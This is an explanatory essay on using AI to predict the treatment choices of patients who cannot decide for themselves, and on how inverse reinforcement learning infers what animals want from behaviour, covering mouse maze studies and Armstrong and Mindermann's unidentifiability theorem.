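Cheng, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, reports that GPT-4 correctly predicted 70.5% of the treatment choices of synthetic (computer-generated) cancer patients, with a 95% interval of 68.3% to 72.7%. In another experiment, its accuracy rose from 53% with five sample answers to 64% with ten, then levelled off. But Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, note that accuracy of about 70% came from data in which preferences were all alike. It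 was still unclear whether the model could tell one patient's preferences from another's, as a personalised predictor must.

*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026), which supports the personalised predictor, relies more on a study by researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind. They used interviews with 1,052 people to build an AI agent for each person, then gave the agents a social survey that the people had also taken. The agents matched people's answers about 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers when they retook the survey two weeks later.

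The 85% figure is relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers. If they repeated 80% of them, for example, the agents would have matched only 68%. Earp and colleagues write that accuracy of around 85% would be much better than most surrogates achieve, but the usual figure of 68% for surrogates isn't adjusted for patients' inconsistency. The interviews were about people's lives in general, so nobody yet knows how well the method would predict medical choices.

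### Checking a prediction against an imagined illness

Starke and colleagues, like most researchers who study surrogates, checked predictions against people's answers to hypothetical questions. These answers are an imperfect ground truth because people may give the answer that sounds most admirable, or choose differently once they are ill. Prince and colleagues distinguish a patient's present preferences about a future illness from the preferences she will have when she is ill, and a model might predict the first but not the second.

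The patient herself cannot fill this gap. She may have left no record of her views, and she cannot answer now. If doctors withhold treatment and she dies, she never will. If she recovers, the illness may have changed her mind about what she would have chosen before it.

Mismatches between people's hypothetical answers and their real choices could hide much of the difference between a good predictor and a poor one. Suppose the two match 70% of the time, which is about how often end-of-life preferences stay stable. If the errors are independent, a predictor that matches 70.6% of hypothetical answers will match about 58% of real choices, and relatives who match 68% will match about 57%. The predictor's lead therefore shrinks from 2.6 percentage points to about one.

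Earp and colleagues suggest studying people who are close to losing capacity. Researchers could predict these patients' choices from older data, compare the predictions with what the patients say shortly before losing capacity, and repeat the questions with any who recover. This would be a much better test, although it would miss people who lose capacity without warning.

Researchers also have to decide what a correct prediction is. Suppose a woman wants to live but would refuse an intravenous drug because she is terrified of needles. Earp and colleagues argue that a predictor should recommend the drug, because that treatment fits her deeper values. That seems the better aim, but the accuracy studies do not measure it. In those studies, recommending the drug would count as a mistake because she would have refused it.

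### When the predictor and the family disagree

Earp and colleagues argued in 2024 that a predictor would be useful even if it were only somewhat more accurate than relatives. For a rough estimate, suppose the decision is between two options, relatives are right 68% of the time, the predictor is right 70.6% of the time, and their errors are independent. When the predictor and relatives agree, they will be right about 84% of the time, but when they disagree, the predictor will be right about 53% of the time.

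A predictor this accurate could therefore reassure a daughter who already thinks her father would refuse surgery, but it would give doctors almost no reason to overrule her. It would also do little to settle the dispute between the young woman's husband and parents. Relatives and predictors probably make some of the same mistakes, for example about patients with unusual views, which would make their agreement less reassuring. A patient with no relatives has more to gain from a predictor, because otherwise the decision may fall to a doctor who knows nothing about her.

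People may not treat the output so cautiously. A language model can sound equally confident whether or not it has good evidence, and some critics fear that relatives who disagree with it will feel they have to prove it wrong. Earp and colleagues propose showing how uncertain each prediction is, and letting families ignore the predictor unless the patient wanted it used. They also think a disagreement could help a family notice that they are following their own wishes instead of the patient's. It might, but a predictor that is wrong in nearly half of all disagreements would often cast suspicion on relatives who had understood the patient correctly.

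### The right answer for the wrong reasons

Suppose a program recommends stopping a man's treatment because he is 80, divorced and lives in a city. He might have made the same choice, but for his own reasons. Some philosophers argue that respecting a patient's autonomy means deciding for reasons the patient would accept, so a program that predicts choices from demographic data would not respect his autonomy even if its predictions were always correct. Others add that a machine cannot appreciate anyone's reasons.

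Earp and colleagues reply that nobody requires relatives to understand a patient's reasons. If a man recently told his son that he would not want a ventilator, the son can pass this on without knowing why. This is a good answer to the complaint that machines do not appreciate reasons, but it does not justify the prediction based on age and divorce, because the son is repeating what his father said. The personalised predictor is meant to address this problem by relying on the patient's own words. Some people might still object to a prediction based on their social media posts, and Earp and colleagues would let them exclude those posts or refuse a predictor altogether.

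Annoni makes a more basic objection in BMJ's *Should artificial intelligence guide surrogate decisions in healthcare?* (2024). Annoni grants that a personalised predictor might be more accurate than relatives, but asks what would justify using one besides sparing them distress. For Annoni, respecting autonomy requires a preference that the patient expressed through an act of self-determination, such as signing a directive. An attitude that a program finds in the patient's emails doesn't meet this requirement because it is not a decision about treatment.

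Earp and colleagues accept that respecting autonomy involves more than satisfying someone's preferences. They think respect comes in degrees, and that following a directive shows more of it than following a prediction. But if Annoni's requirement were the only way to respect autonomy, it would also rule out most substituted judgment by relatives, who usually have to rely on the patient's remarks and habits. It seems more plausible that a daughter who acts on what she knows of her father shows him some respect, even though he never made the decision himself. A program that drew on the same evidence could help her do this.

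### Marchegiani's dilemma

In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) examines whether the program really draws on that evidence. "P4" is the usual abbreviation for the personalised predictor. Marchegiani argues that if the patient's writing contains statements relevant to the decision, relatives and doctors should read them themselves. If it doesn't, the model will fill the gap with patterns from its general training, and may express them in the patient's own style. Her family could then mistake a guess about the population for her wishes.

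Marchegiani gives the example of Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash and will be completely paralysed if she survives. For most of her life, Alice belonged to a church that teaches that withdrawing life support from paralysed people is a sin, and she often repeated this view. Recently she told a close friend that she had doubts, but she hid them from her family. A fine-tuned model tends to reproduce what appears most often in its training text, so it would probably predict that Alice wants life support. Giving private messages more weight would not help, because she expressed both views in private messages.

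Marchegiani proposes a *patient preference retriever* instead. It would use *vector search*, which represents each passage as a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings are close together, then finds the passages closest to the question. The retriever would show Alice's statements word for word, with the date, the setting and a link to the original, grouped by whether they support or oppose life support. Her family and doctors would decide what the statements meant.

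This is a safer design, since anyone can check a quotation. But sorting the quotations still requires judgement. In Marchegiani's example of the output, Alice's registration as an organ donor appears as evidence against life-sustaining treatment, although it shows only what she wanted after her death. The search could also miss an important message. And because it reproduces messages exactly, it could reveal an affair to Alice's husband or a friend's secrets to her parents. Marchegiani suggests that someone bound by confidentiality could review the results first.

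The dilemma also leaves out an intermediate case. Alice might never have mentioned life support, but she might have turned down several risky treatments, dreaded depending on others and given up a good job to live near the sea. Each fact is weak evidence alone, but together they might support a prediction, and relatives often reason from such clues. Earp and colleagues hope that a model could learn the general structure of a person's preferences from similar evidence, but nobody has shown that a model can do this for medical choices.

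To test whether a patient's writing helps a model predict the patient's choices, researchers could train the model on a stranger's writing instead and compare the accuracy. If the accuracy stayed the same, the patient's writing had not helped.

In defending the predictor, Earp and colleagues imagine it explaining a prediction by citing an email in which a man named John said he would never want to live like a friend's father, who could not communicate after a stroke. They call this a relevant but not decisive reason. A retriever would find the same email. Since language models sometimes invent such details, a predictor that gave reasons of this kind would need a retriever to check them.

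### Helping people record their wishes

Funer and Hempeler accept that predictors may help when a patient has left no instructions. To reduce the number of such patients, they want developers to put more effort into tools that help people make and record decisions while they can. One existing app simulates what life might be like in different states of health, so that users can say which they would accept. Other tools prompt doctors to start the conversation, or store directives where a hospital can find them.

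Earp and colleagues reply that people have promoted advance care planning for decades with limited success. They cite a review that found no evidence that it influences end-of-life decisions or makes treatment more likely to match patients' goals. Funer and Hempeler agree that the record is mixed, but think better tools could improve it.

Both sides like the idea of using a predictor before a patient loses capacity. It could draft a directive for her to correct and sign. This largely avoids the problem of ground truth, because she can say what is wrong with the draft. If she thinks it through, the directive also becomes her own decision rather than a prediction. Some people would probably approve whatever the program wrote without reading it carefully. Researchers could measure this by putting deliberate mistakes in some drafts, seeing who notices, and correcting the mistakes before anyone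 signs.

### Predicting the adult a child will become

Children who have never had capacity have no earlier autonomous preferences, but most will have them later. Wilkinson and colleagues consider whether a predictor could estimate those later preferences. They begin with a case based on that of Hannah Jones, a British girl with heart failure caused by her treatment for leukaemia. At 12 she refused a heart transplant, although doctors expected her to die within months without one. She later changed her mind, had the operation, and said at 18 that she was glad.

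Wilkinson and colleagues reject the idea that a program that had foreseen this would justify operating at once, by a kind of substituted judgment in reverse. An adult who writes a directive has a stake in what happens to her later, which helps give her authority over it. A future adult cannot have authority over the child because she does not exist yet. In a case like Hannah's, the adult might exist only because doctors had overruled the child in that adult's name.

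Wilkinson and colleagues think predicted preferences could still help people judge a child's best interests. The future adult may know better than anyone how she copes with illness and what matters to her. A predictor might also estimate whether a child would keep resisting treatment, which affects how much harm forcing it on her would do. A doctor could also simply tell a teenager that she will probably see things differently in a few years, and let her think about it. Wilkinson and colleagues see the most promise for adolescents who lack full capacity now but will have it later. On the usual view of autonomy, a predicted change of mind would not justify overruling a teenager who has capacity, since adults are allowed to make choices they will regret.

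Even accurate predictions can be hard to use, because a decision can shape the preferences by which people later judge it. Suppose 90% of children who have a treatment are later glad they had it, and 90% of those who go without it are later glad they did. The child will probably grow up to approve of either choice, so that approval cannot show which is better. The evidence can also be one-sided, because only children who survive can later say what they think of the decision.

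### Patients who will never have capacity

A population predictor would probably have predicted that Joseph Saikewicz would choose chemotherapy, because most people with his illness accept it. But unlike them, he could not have understood why the treatment was making him sick.

More data would not solve this problem. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that researchers can never ask a patient who has never had capacity whether the prediction was right. They also can't ask people who were once like her, because the group includes only people who never gain capacity. The most similar people who can answer don't have her impairment, and a lifelong impairment probably affects what a person values. A program could instead try to predict what she will want in a year, when she will still lack capacity. Wilkinson and colleagues think such predictions should have no formal role, and that decisions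 should rest on her best interests, including her present likes and dislikes.

Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, propose using predictors for best-interests decisions too. They argue that even if impersonal data should not be used in substituted judgment, it could make best-interests decisions more accurate, consistent and fast. They see these decisions, which are common in intensive care, as a "safe harbour" where developers could improve predictors without much controversy.

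The objection to impersonal data is much weaker when an unconscious patient has no relatives and no known wishes. What similar people choose is useful evidence about what would be good for the patient, and doctors already rely on their own impressions of what a reasonable person would want. A survey of thousands of people would probably be less biased than one tired doctor's impression.

A prediction of what a patient would choose is not a measure of what is good for him, even when the legal standard is his best interests. *Proxy consent to clinical research participation* points out that if best interests meant only a person's preferences, the standard would be the same as substituted judgment. A predictor's accuracy about choices would therefore not show how accurate it was about interests. It could also be consistently wrong, for instance by undervaluing life with a disability because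 the healthy people in its survey did. Patients without relatives have nobody to notice such a mistake, so developing predictors for them may be less safe than the term "best interests" suggests.

For someone like Saikewicz, a program could more usefully predict how long he would live with each treatment, how much pain he would have, and how often staff would have to restrain him. Doctors can check such predictions against what happens to similar patients, including those who never speak. People would still have to decide how much each of these outcomes matters, and the best evidence may be how he behaves when he is frightened, comfortable or in pain.

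## How does inverse reinforcement learning infer wants from behaviour?

In preference and demand tests, the experimenter decides what an animal can choose between. Outside such tests, behaviour is a long series of small actions, most of which bring no benefit by themselves. In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), mice roamed freely in a maze, each making about 2,000 turns an hour, very few of which led to a drink. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) uses records of such behaviour to infer what an animal or person is trying to achieve.

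### A mouse in a maze

Suppose a mouse is looking for water in a maze. Its *state* is its situation, here the junction it has reached, and its *actions* are the turns it can take there. Its *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, such as a 90% chance of turning left at the first junction. The *reward function* represents what the mouse values, and might assign 1 to the place with water and 0 to every other place.

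Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts with behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and finds a good policy by trial and error.

Rewards alone don't explain why the mouse turns left at a junction with no water. The program also needs the long-run value of each turn, usually written *Q*. If each turn leads to one known place, then

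$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here *r(s,a)* is the immediate reward for action *a* in state *s*, and *s′* is the state the mouse reaches next. The *discount factor* *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If *γ* is 0.9, the step into the water is worth 1, the step before it is worth 0.9, and the step before that is worth 0.81. A turn towards the water therefore has value long before the mouse can drink.

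### From perfect choices to likely ones

The computer scientist Stuart Russell suggested inverse reinforcement learning partly as a way to model human and animal behaviour, according to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Andrew Ng and Russell then developed algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) list bee foraging and birdsong among the behaviours it might explain.

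Ng and Russell assumed that the behaviour was optimal, so the agent always took an action with the highest *Q*. Real mice are less consistent, and might take the arm with water nine times in ten. Under Ng and Russell's assumption, the tenth run means the two arms must be equally good, but that wouldn't explain why the mouse usually chooses the water.

Later methods assume that better actions are likelier but not certain:

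$$P(a \mid s) \propto \exp(\beta \, Q(s,a))$$

This is the choice rule from reward learning, with long-run value in place of immediate reward and *β* again measuring how reliably the agent picks the better option. With two arms, the rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{water arm})}{P(\text{empty arm})} = \exp\big(\beta\,(Q_{\text{water}} - Q_{\text{empty}})\big)$$

For the mouse that takes the water arm nine times in ten, the ratio is 9, so the difference in value is ln 9 divided by *β*. That is about 2.2 if *β* is 1 and about 1.1 if *β* is 2.

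With only ten runs, the estimate is very uncertain. If *β* is 1, the 95% interval for the difference is about 0.2 to 6. With 900 water runs out of 1,000, it narrows to between 2.0 and 2.4. But more runs would not reveal *β*, so researchers have to assume a value or pick one that works well. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried four settings, equivalent to *β* values from 1 to 100, and rescaled the rewards to between 0 and 1 for display. A map on this scale can show that a mouse values one place more than another, but not that one mouse wants water more than another mouse does.

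The inferred reward also depends on the discount factor, *γ*. Suppose the water is five steps beyond the junction, the other arm is empty, and *β* is 1. A difference of 2.2 at the junction then implies that the water has a reward of about 2.8 if *γ* is 0.95, but about 13 if *γ* is 0.7. Ke and colleagues used 0.95 because it is standard, and found that using 0.7 made little difference in one of their datasets. Zheng (2023) instead treated the discount factor as unknown in a thesis that applied IRL to wild vervet monkeys looking for food.

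The mouse's tenth run could have been a mistake, or the mouse could have had a reason the observer missed, such as a noise in the water arm. Economists who study repeated choices usually assume hidden reasons of this kind. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that this assumption leads to the same formula as assuming mistakes. A program will therefore infer the same values under either explanation, but a carer would want to know which was right, because guiding the mouse to the water arm would have been unhelpful if it had a good reason to avoid it that day.

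Some apparent mistakes form a pattern. In *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023) analysed how nine mice chose between two spouts, only one of which gave water at any time. The experimenters swapped the working spout once a mouse usually chose correctly. For a few trials, mostly just after a swap, the mice tended to alternate between spouts whether or not the last one had given water. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as deliberate exploration, whereas a model with a single goal would treat many of these choices as errors.

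### Letting the goal change

Most early studies of animals used one reward function throughout. Ke and colleagues list studies of flocking pigeons, migrating shearwaters, fed and unfed worms, and rats before and after training. A single function works poorly for a mouse that drinks and then goes home. It would have to reward both places all the time, so it couldn't explain why the mouse prefers one now and the other a minute later.

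Researchers have used Rosenberg and colleagues' maze to test methods that allow goals to change. The maze has 63 junctions and 64 dead ends, and connects to a home cage with bedding and food. Ten mice that had gone without water for up to 24 hours could enter it freely, one at a time, for seven hours in the dark. One dead end had a port that gave a drop of water and then nothing for 90 seconds. All ten mice found it within about 33 minutes. By late in the night, about 75% of their trips from the entrance to the port took the shortest route.

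Researchers have analysed these mice with three methods that share the same basic procedure. The program receives no information about where the water or the home cage is. It starts with a rough estimate of several reward functions, one for each goal. For every step, it estimates the probability that the mouse was pursuing each goal, given the turn it took. It then refits each reward function, giving most weight to the steps in which the mouse was probably pursuing that goal, and repeats the process until the results settle.

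Zhu and colleagues' method, *hierarchical inverse Q-learning*, assumes that the chance of switching goals depends only on the current goal. In the thirsty mice, it found two goals, which Zhu and colleagues called "thirsty" and "tired". The first led the mice straight to the water port, and the second led them back to the entrance. The first dominated early in the recorded sequences and the second later, as one would expect if the mice drank their fill and then went home.

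Rosenberg and colleagues had also recorded ten mice with free water in the home cage. For these mice, Zhu and colleagues' program found a goal of lingering in the maze, which they called "exploring", and again one of returning to the entrance, but no "thirsty" goal. The port in the maze gave these mice no water, so the "thirsty" goal might have been absent because they did not need water, or because they never learned that the port could supply it. An experiment that gave water at the port to both groups could distinguish between these explanations.

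In SWIRL, Ke and colleagues' method, the mouse's location can affect when it switches goals, and the reward for a place can depend on where the mouse has just been. The method identified the mouse's goals as reaching water, returning home and exploring. While the mouse was exploring, arriving at the port from elsewhere had a reward of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Once it was there, leaving had a reward of 1.0 and staying only 0.4. This fits the 90-second wait, although the program was given no information about it.

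Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026) introduced the newest method, PRISM, in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*. PRISM uses a small neural network with a memory to estimate the mouse's current goal from everything the mouse has done so far. This could help with states such as tiredness, which build up gradually. PRISM found much the same three goals as SWIRL.

### Better predictions, and how many goals

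Sheng and colleagues compared the methods on sequences the programs had not trained on. They used the average *log-likelihood*, the logarithm of the probability a model gave to each turn the mouse actually took. A model that gave every one of those turns a probability of 100% would score 0. PRISM scored −0.65, equivalent to a typical probability of about 52%, and SWIRL scored −0.73, or about 48%. With only one goal, PRISM scored −0.87, or about 42%.

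Allowing several goals clearly helps, but PRISM's lead over SWIRL is less convincing. In the labyrinth tests, PRISM's network estimated the mouse's goal from both its position and the turn it was taking, so the estimate used information about the turn that the model was supposed to predict. A fair forecast would use only what happened before the turn.

The researchers chose the number of goals in different ways.

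| Method | What affects a switch of goal | Goals reported in the thirsty mice | How the researchers chose the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical inverse Q-learning | The current goal | Water, returning to the entrance | A score that penalises extra complexity |
| SWIRL | The current goal and the mouse's location | Water, home, exploring | They tested two to five and kept three for simplicity |
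| PRISM | The mouse's history | Water, home, exploring | Readability and comparison with SWIRL |

SWIRL's predictions levelled off after four goals, but the fourth mostly split exploring into two similar goals. PRISM's score kept improving, to −0.59 with four goals and −0.52 with six. Sheng and colleagues kept three because the maze had two obvious events, drinking and going home, and exploring covered most of the rest. Zhu and colleagues argue that choosing the number by hand usefully lets researchers decide how much detail they want. Choosing this way is reasonable for describing behaviour, but three reported goals are then not evidence that the mouse has exactly three wants.

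The agreement between these methods is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they were all applied to the same mice. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (Wang, Ke and colleagues, 2025) reported similar reward maps too, but it started from an earlier study's division of the behaviour into goals. Testing the methods on a second group of mice in a different maze would be more informative than applying a fifth method to the same mice.

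### Comparing inferred rewards with dopamine

All the tests so far compare a model of behaviour with more behaviour, so a reward function can pass them without matching anything inside the animal. Researchers can fully check inferred rewards in simulations, where they set the true rewards themselves. When Ke and colleagues did this, their full model recovered the rewards accurately. But a simulated agent follows the choice rule by design, and nobody knows how closely a mouse follows it.

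Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used a rarer kind of evidence, recordings of mice wandering around an empty arena while sensors tracked dopamine in part of the brain. Software had already divided the mice's movements into short units such as grooming, sniffing and running. Wu and colleagues treated each unit as a state and the next unit as an action, and inferred rewards from 159 sequences.

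There was good reason to expect these rewards to resemble the dopamine signal. Dopamine neurons carry signals related to reward, and when an earlier study of the same recordings used dopamine as the reward for a simulated learner, the learner reproduced the order of the mice's movements. If dopamine helps shape what a mouse does next, a program that infers rewards from the mouse's movements should recover something like the dopamine signal.

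Most IRL methods infer one fixed reward for each action. Wu and colleagues instead inferred a range of possible rewards and how likely each was, because dopamine varies even when a mouse repeats the same movement. They first tested this on a simulated agent that preferred reliable rewards. It could go to either of two rewarding places, one where the reward varied from visit to visit and one where it was reliable, and it chose the reliable one nine times in ten. Under the simple choice rule, this would imply a difference in value of ln 9. With the new method, they inferred that both places were rewarding and that the reward at one was variable. This could matter for animals, since a hen that avoids an unreliable feeder may still like the food in it.

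For the mice, average inferred reward and average dopamine had a correlation of about 0.3, which accounts for only about 9% of the variation. The comparison was also not completely independent, because Wu and colleagues chose a lopsided shape for the rewards partly because of what was known about dopamine. When Ke and colleagues analysed the same dataset with five goals, the correlation ranged from 0.04 to 0.48, depending on the goal.

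Still, the rewards inferred from movements alone had some relation to a signal recorded in the brain, which testing on held-out turns could not have shown. Wu and colleagues claim only to have found a reward function compatible with the behaviour and their assumptions, not the one true reward function.

Berridge and Robinson's rats still seemed to like sugar after losing nearly all their dopamine, so dopamine seems to be better evidence of wanting than of liking. Even a reward function that perfectly matched the mice's dopamine would therefore probably not show what they enjoyed.

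### What a reward map leaves out

In these studies, models with changing goals predicted mice's movements better than models with one goal, and described those movements in a form people can understand. The studies do not show that the inferred rewards measure what is good for the mice. The water port has a high reward in the maze because the experimenters had withheld water, so the reward is not evidence that a mouse is better off in a maze with a hidden water port than in a cage with a full bottle.

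The names researchers give the goals can also mislead. Zhu and colleagues called the return to the entrance "tired", while Ke and colleagues called it "home". But the home cage also contained the only food, so a mouse heading there may have been hungry. Depending on the reason, the maze might need bedding, a shelter or a feeder. The mice also didn't always want to be in the cage. When an experimenter lifted its lid at the end of the night, some fled into the maze.

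"Exploring" has a similar problem. Rosenberg and colleagues found that simple rules about which way to turn at each junction largely explained how the mice searched, without the mice needing to remember every place they had visited. An IRL program can only model the same turns using rewards, so it will assign rewards to places even if the mouse is only following a turning habit. In the empty arena, two of the five goals that Ke and colleagues inferred strongly rewarded pausing, and these became more common over time. A mouse may pause because it is calm, tired or afraid, and the reward for pausing is the same in each case.

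The program also cannot learn how much an animal wants something that its surroundings don't offer. Each mouse was alone, so its route could not show how much it wanted company. The early tests of hens' preferences had the same limit.

### Uses outside the laboratory

No published study seems to have used IRL to set an animal's living conditions, or to infer what an infant or a severely impaired person wants. The animal studies have aimed to explain behaviour or relate it to the brain. Engineers have used IRL to teach machines from human demonstrations, for example to fly a model helicopter or drive in a particular style. Rawat and Rust believe its largest practical use is in Google Maps, where it was used to infer people's route preferences from 110 million trips and improved recommendations by 16 to 24%.

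Economists already use closely related methods to judge what would make people better off. Rawat and Rust describe a study in which researchers inferred Danish consumers' preferences from how they owned and traded cars under high taxes. The researchers then calculated that a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on petrol would benefit most citizens. Unlike the mouse studies, this one treats inferred preferences as a guide to welfare, though Danish drivers, unlike mice, can dispute the result.

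The technical demands may partly explain why nobody has tried this with infants or impaired people. The SWIRL and PRISM analyses of the labyrinth both used 238 sequences of 500 steps, and a person who can barely move produces far fewer actions. PRISM also needs a fixed list of states and actions, and a model of where each action leads. What happens after a baby cries depends on which carer hears it, so the program would also need a model of what the baby expects the carer to do.

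Farm animals are a more realistic place to start, because cameras can already record their movements for months. Researchers could infer a reward function from the behaviour of hens in one barn and use it to predict which changes to the barn the hens would use most. They could test this by making those changes in some barns and different changes in others, then comparing how much the hens used them, as well as their injuries and signs of stress. If the hens used the predicted changes but their health got worse, the program would have inferred what they wanted but not what was good for them.

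## Why does behaviour alone not settle what a being wants?

Suppose a farmer opens a door between a barn and a grassy range every morning, and one hen never goes out. An inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) program that assumes she does what she values most will give the barn a high reward and the range a low one. She may have no interest in the range, in which case the farmer can leave things as they are. She may want the grass but fear the open sky, in which case a few trees outside might help. Or she may not know that the range is there, in which case someone could show it to her. She behaves the same way in all three cases, so watching her stay inside for another year won't tell the farmer which is true.

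### Changing what the animal can choose

Some of the uncertainty about rewards concerns their scale and zero point. Adding the same amount to every reward, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, never changes which actions are best. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of four places with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4. An agent would behave the same way if those rewards were 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. They consider the difference superficial, which is right if the aim is to predict what an animal will do. It matters more for welfare, because a hen who is miserable everywhere can make the same choices as one who is content everywhere.

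Uncertainty also arises when an animal can only take or leave several things together. Outside this barn, the grass always comes with the open sky, so the hen's choice can't show what she thinks of each. Amin and Singh illustrate the problem with an agent in a grid of squares that always takes a shortest path to a square called *x*. It may value only *x*, or it may also value another square, *y*, a little and pass through it whenever that doesn't lengthen the trip. Moving the walls can show which is true. In one new layout, the agent's route shows that it values *y*. In another, it goes to *y* instead of *x* if *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* is at most four. If each extra step reduced the value of a reward by a fifth, *y* would have to be worth at least about 21% as much as *x* (0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21).

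An experimenter who could arrange the options freely could learn much more. In Amin and Singh's method, the experimenter pairs up the places, lets the agent choose within each pair, then pairs up the winners and repeats until one place is left. With 100 places, this finds the best one in seven rounds, and a similar process finds the worst. The experimenter then offers the agent a choice between each remaining place for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the agent switches. If it switches when the gamble has a 30% chance of the best place, the certain place is worth 0.3 on a scale from 0 (the worst) to 1 (the best). About 20 experiments would put all 100 places on this scale to within 0.01.

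Without new layouts, the estimates can be poor. Amin and Singh simulated 10-by-10 mazes in which the largest reward was 10. They tried many ways of estimating the rewards from a single maze, and even the best was typically off by more than 5 for at least one square.

Animal welfare scientists were changing the options they gave animals long before anyone described this in terms of IRL. In those terms, when Dawkins added an outdoor run to her hens' options, she was observing the same reward function in a new environment. The farmer could do something similar by covering part of the range with netting and leaves, or by leading the hen outside several times before giving her the choice again.

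| Explanation | If the farmer covers the range | If the farmer shows her the range |
|---|---|---|
| She has no interest in the range | She stays in | She stays in |
| She wants the grass but fears the open sky | She goes out | She stays in |
| She does not know the range is there | She stays in | She goes out |

These predictions depend on assumptions about how the hen turns wants into actions. If she goes out under the cover, she may want the cover and not the grass. If she stays in after several visits, being led outside may have frightened her, and if she goes out, she may have lost a fear through the visits rather than learned something new. The farmer could test each possibility with a further experiment, such as putting the same cover inside the barn, but those experiments would need assumptions too. Amin and Singh's method avoids this difficulty only because their agent acts optimally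 in every maze.

### Any want can fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption that the agent acts well. They describe a being by two things: a reward function *R* and a *planner* *p*, which is the process, rational or not, that turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all the being's skill, ignorance, habits and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy *π* that results:

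$$p(R) = \pi$$

Their theorem is that for any policy *π* and any reward function *R*, there is a planner *p* such that *p*(*R*) = *π*. To prove it, let *p* be the planner that produces *π* whatever reward function it receives.

A hen who stays in the barn might love the range more than anything else but have a planner that keeps her inside regardless. Nobody believes that hens work that way, but an observer can't rule it out by watching the hen, because such a planner would produce exactly the behaviour she shows. The grounds for rejecting this explanation have to come from something other than her behaviour.

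Armstrong and Mindermann give three explanations of this kind, which they call degenerate. Each fits any behaviour whatsoever.

| Planner | Reward function | What it would mean for the hen |
|---|---|---|
| Produces the observed behaviour whatever the rewards are | Zero for everything | She wants nothing, and acts by a fixed rule |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | All she wants is to do exactly what she does |
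| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | She hates everything she does, and always picks the worst option |

A sensible explanation of behaviour also has an opposite that fits the behaviour equally well. If a hen often finds food and eats it, she may want food and be fairly good at getting what she wants. But the same behaviour fits a hen who hates food and is fairly good at getting what she hates. The second explanation reverses both what she finds rewarding and how she acts on it, so it predicts the same actions as the first. An AI system that used the second explanation would try to help her by taking her food away.

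The theorem also limits what a cautious system could achieve. The *regret* of a policy is how much less it earns than the best possible policy, measured by the true reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues, which says that if the true reward function could be anything, then for every policy *π* a system might follow,

$$\max_{R} \text{Reg}(\pi, R) \;\geq\; \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{\pi', R} \text{Reg}(\pi', R)$$

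Some reward function makes the system's regret at least half the worst possible regret. Suppose an open door is worth either +1 or −1 to the hens, and a closed door is worth the opposite. A controller that always opens the door, or always closes it, may lose 2. One that tosses a coin each morning loses 1 on average either way, and no controller can guarantee a smaller loss. This is a worst case, and nobody thinks all reward functions are equally likely, but an observer who calls some unlikely is already relying on something besides behaviour.

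### Why simplicity and more data do not help

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data by preferring the simpler one, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Running any explanation's planner on its reward function reproduces the behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. The degenerate explanations add only a line or two to that description, so they are close to the shortest possible.

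Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible explanation will be longer, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how serious each one is. They point out that people disagree about what counts as irrational, and that nobody has found a simple rule for it. This part of the argument is weaker, and they acknowledge that it is mostly qualitative. The shortest description of a hen's behaviour might well use her real wants and habits, much as the shortest description of a table of eclipses uses the laws of motion. If so, the degenerate explanations would be slightly longer than the true one.

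Preferring simpler explanations would do little to rule out the idea that a hen eats because she hates food and acts against her own wants. Written as a program, that explanation is only two minus signs longer than the sensible one, that she likes food and acts to get it. In a programming language built around penalties instead of rewards, the sensible explanation might be the one that needs the minus signs.

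More recordings would not help either, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows exactly what the being would do in every situation. A more powerful AI model could predict the hen's movements better, but that would not show which of these explanations is right, since they all predict the same movements. It might still infer what she wants better than a weaker model by using more information about the anatomy and history of hens, which is evidence from outside her behaviour.

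### How wrong can the assumed planner be?

In practice every IRL program assumes some planner, usually one that makes better actions more likely. No real animal follows such a rule exactly, so it matters how much error the inference can tolerate. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked this out mathematically for the standard assumptions. A program that assumes perfect choices tolerates no error, but one that assumes noisy choices can still identify the best course of action if the being has some chance of taking every action and is most likely to take the best one. If the program is wrong only about *β*, the reliability of the being's choices, it also ranks all the other courses of action correctly.

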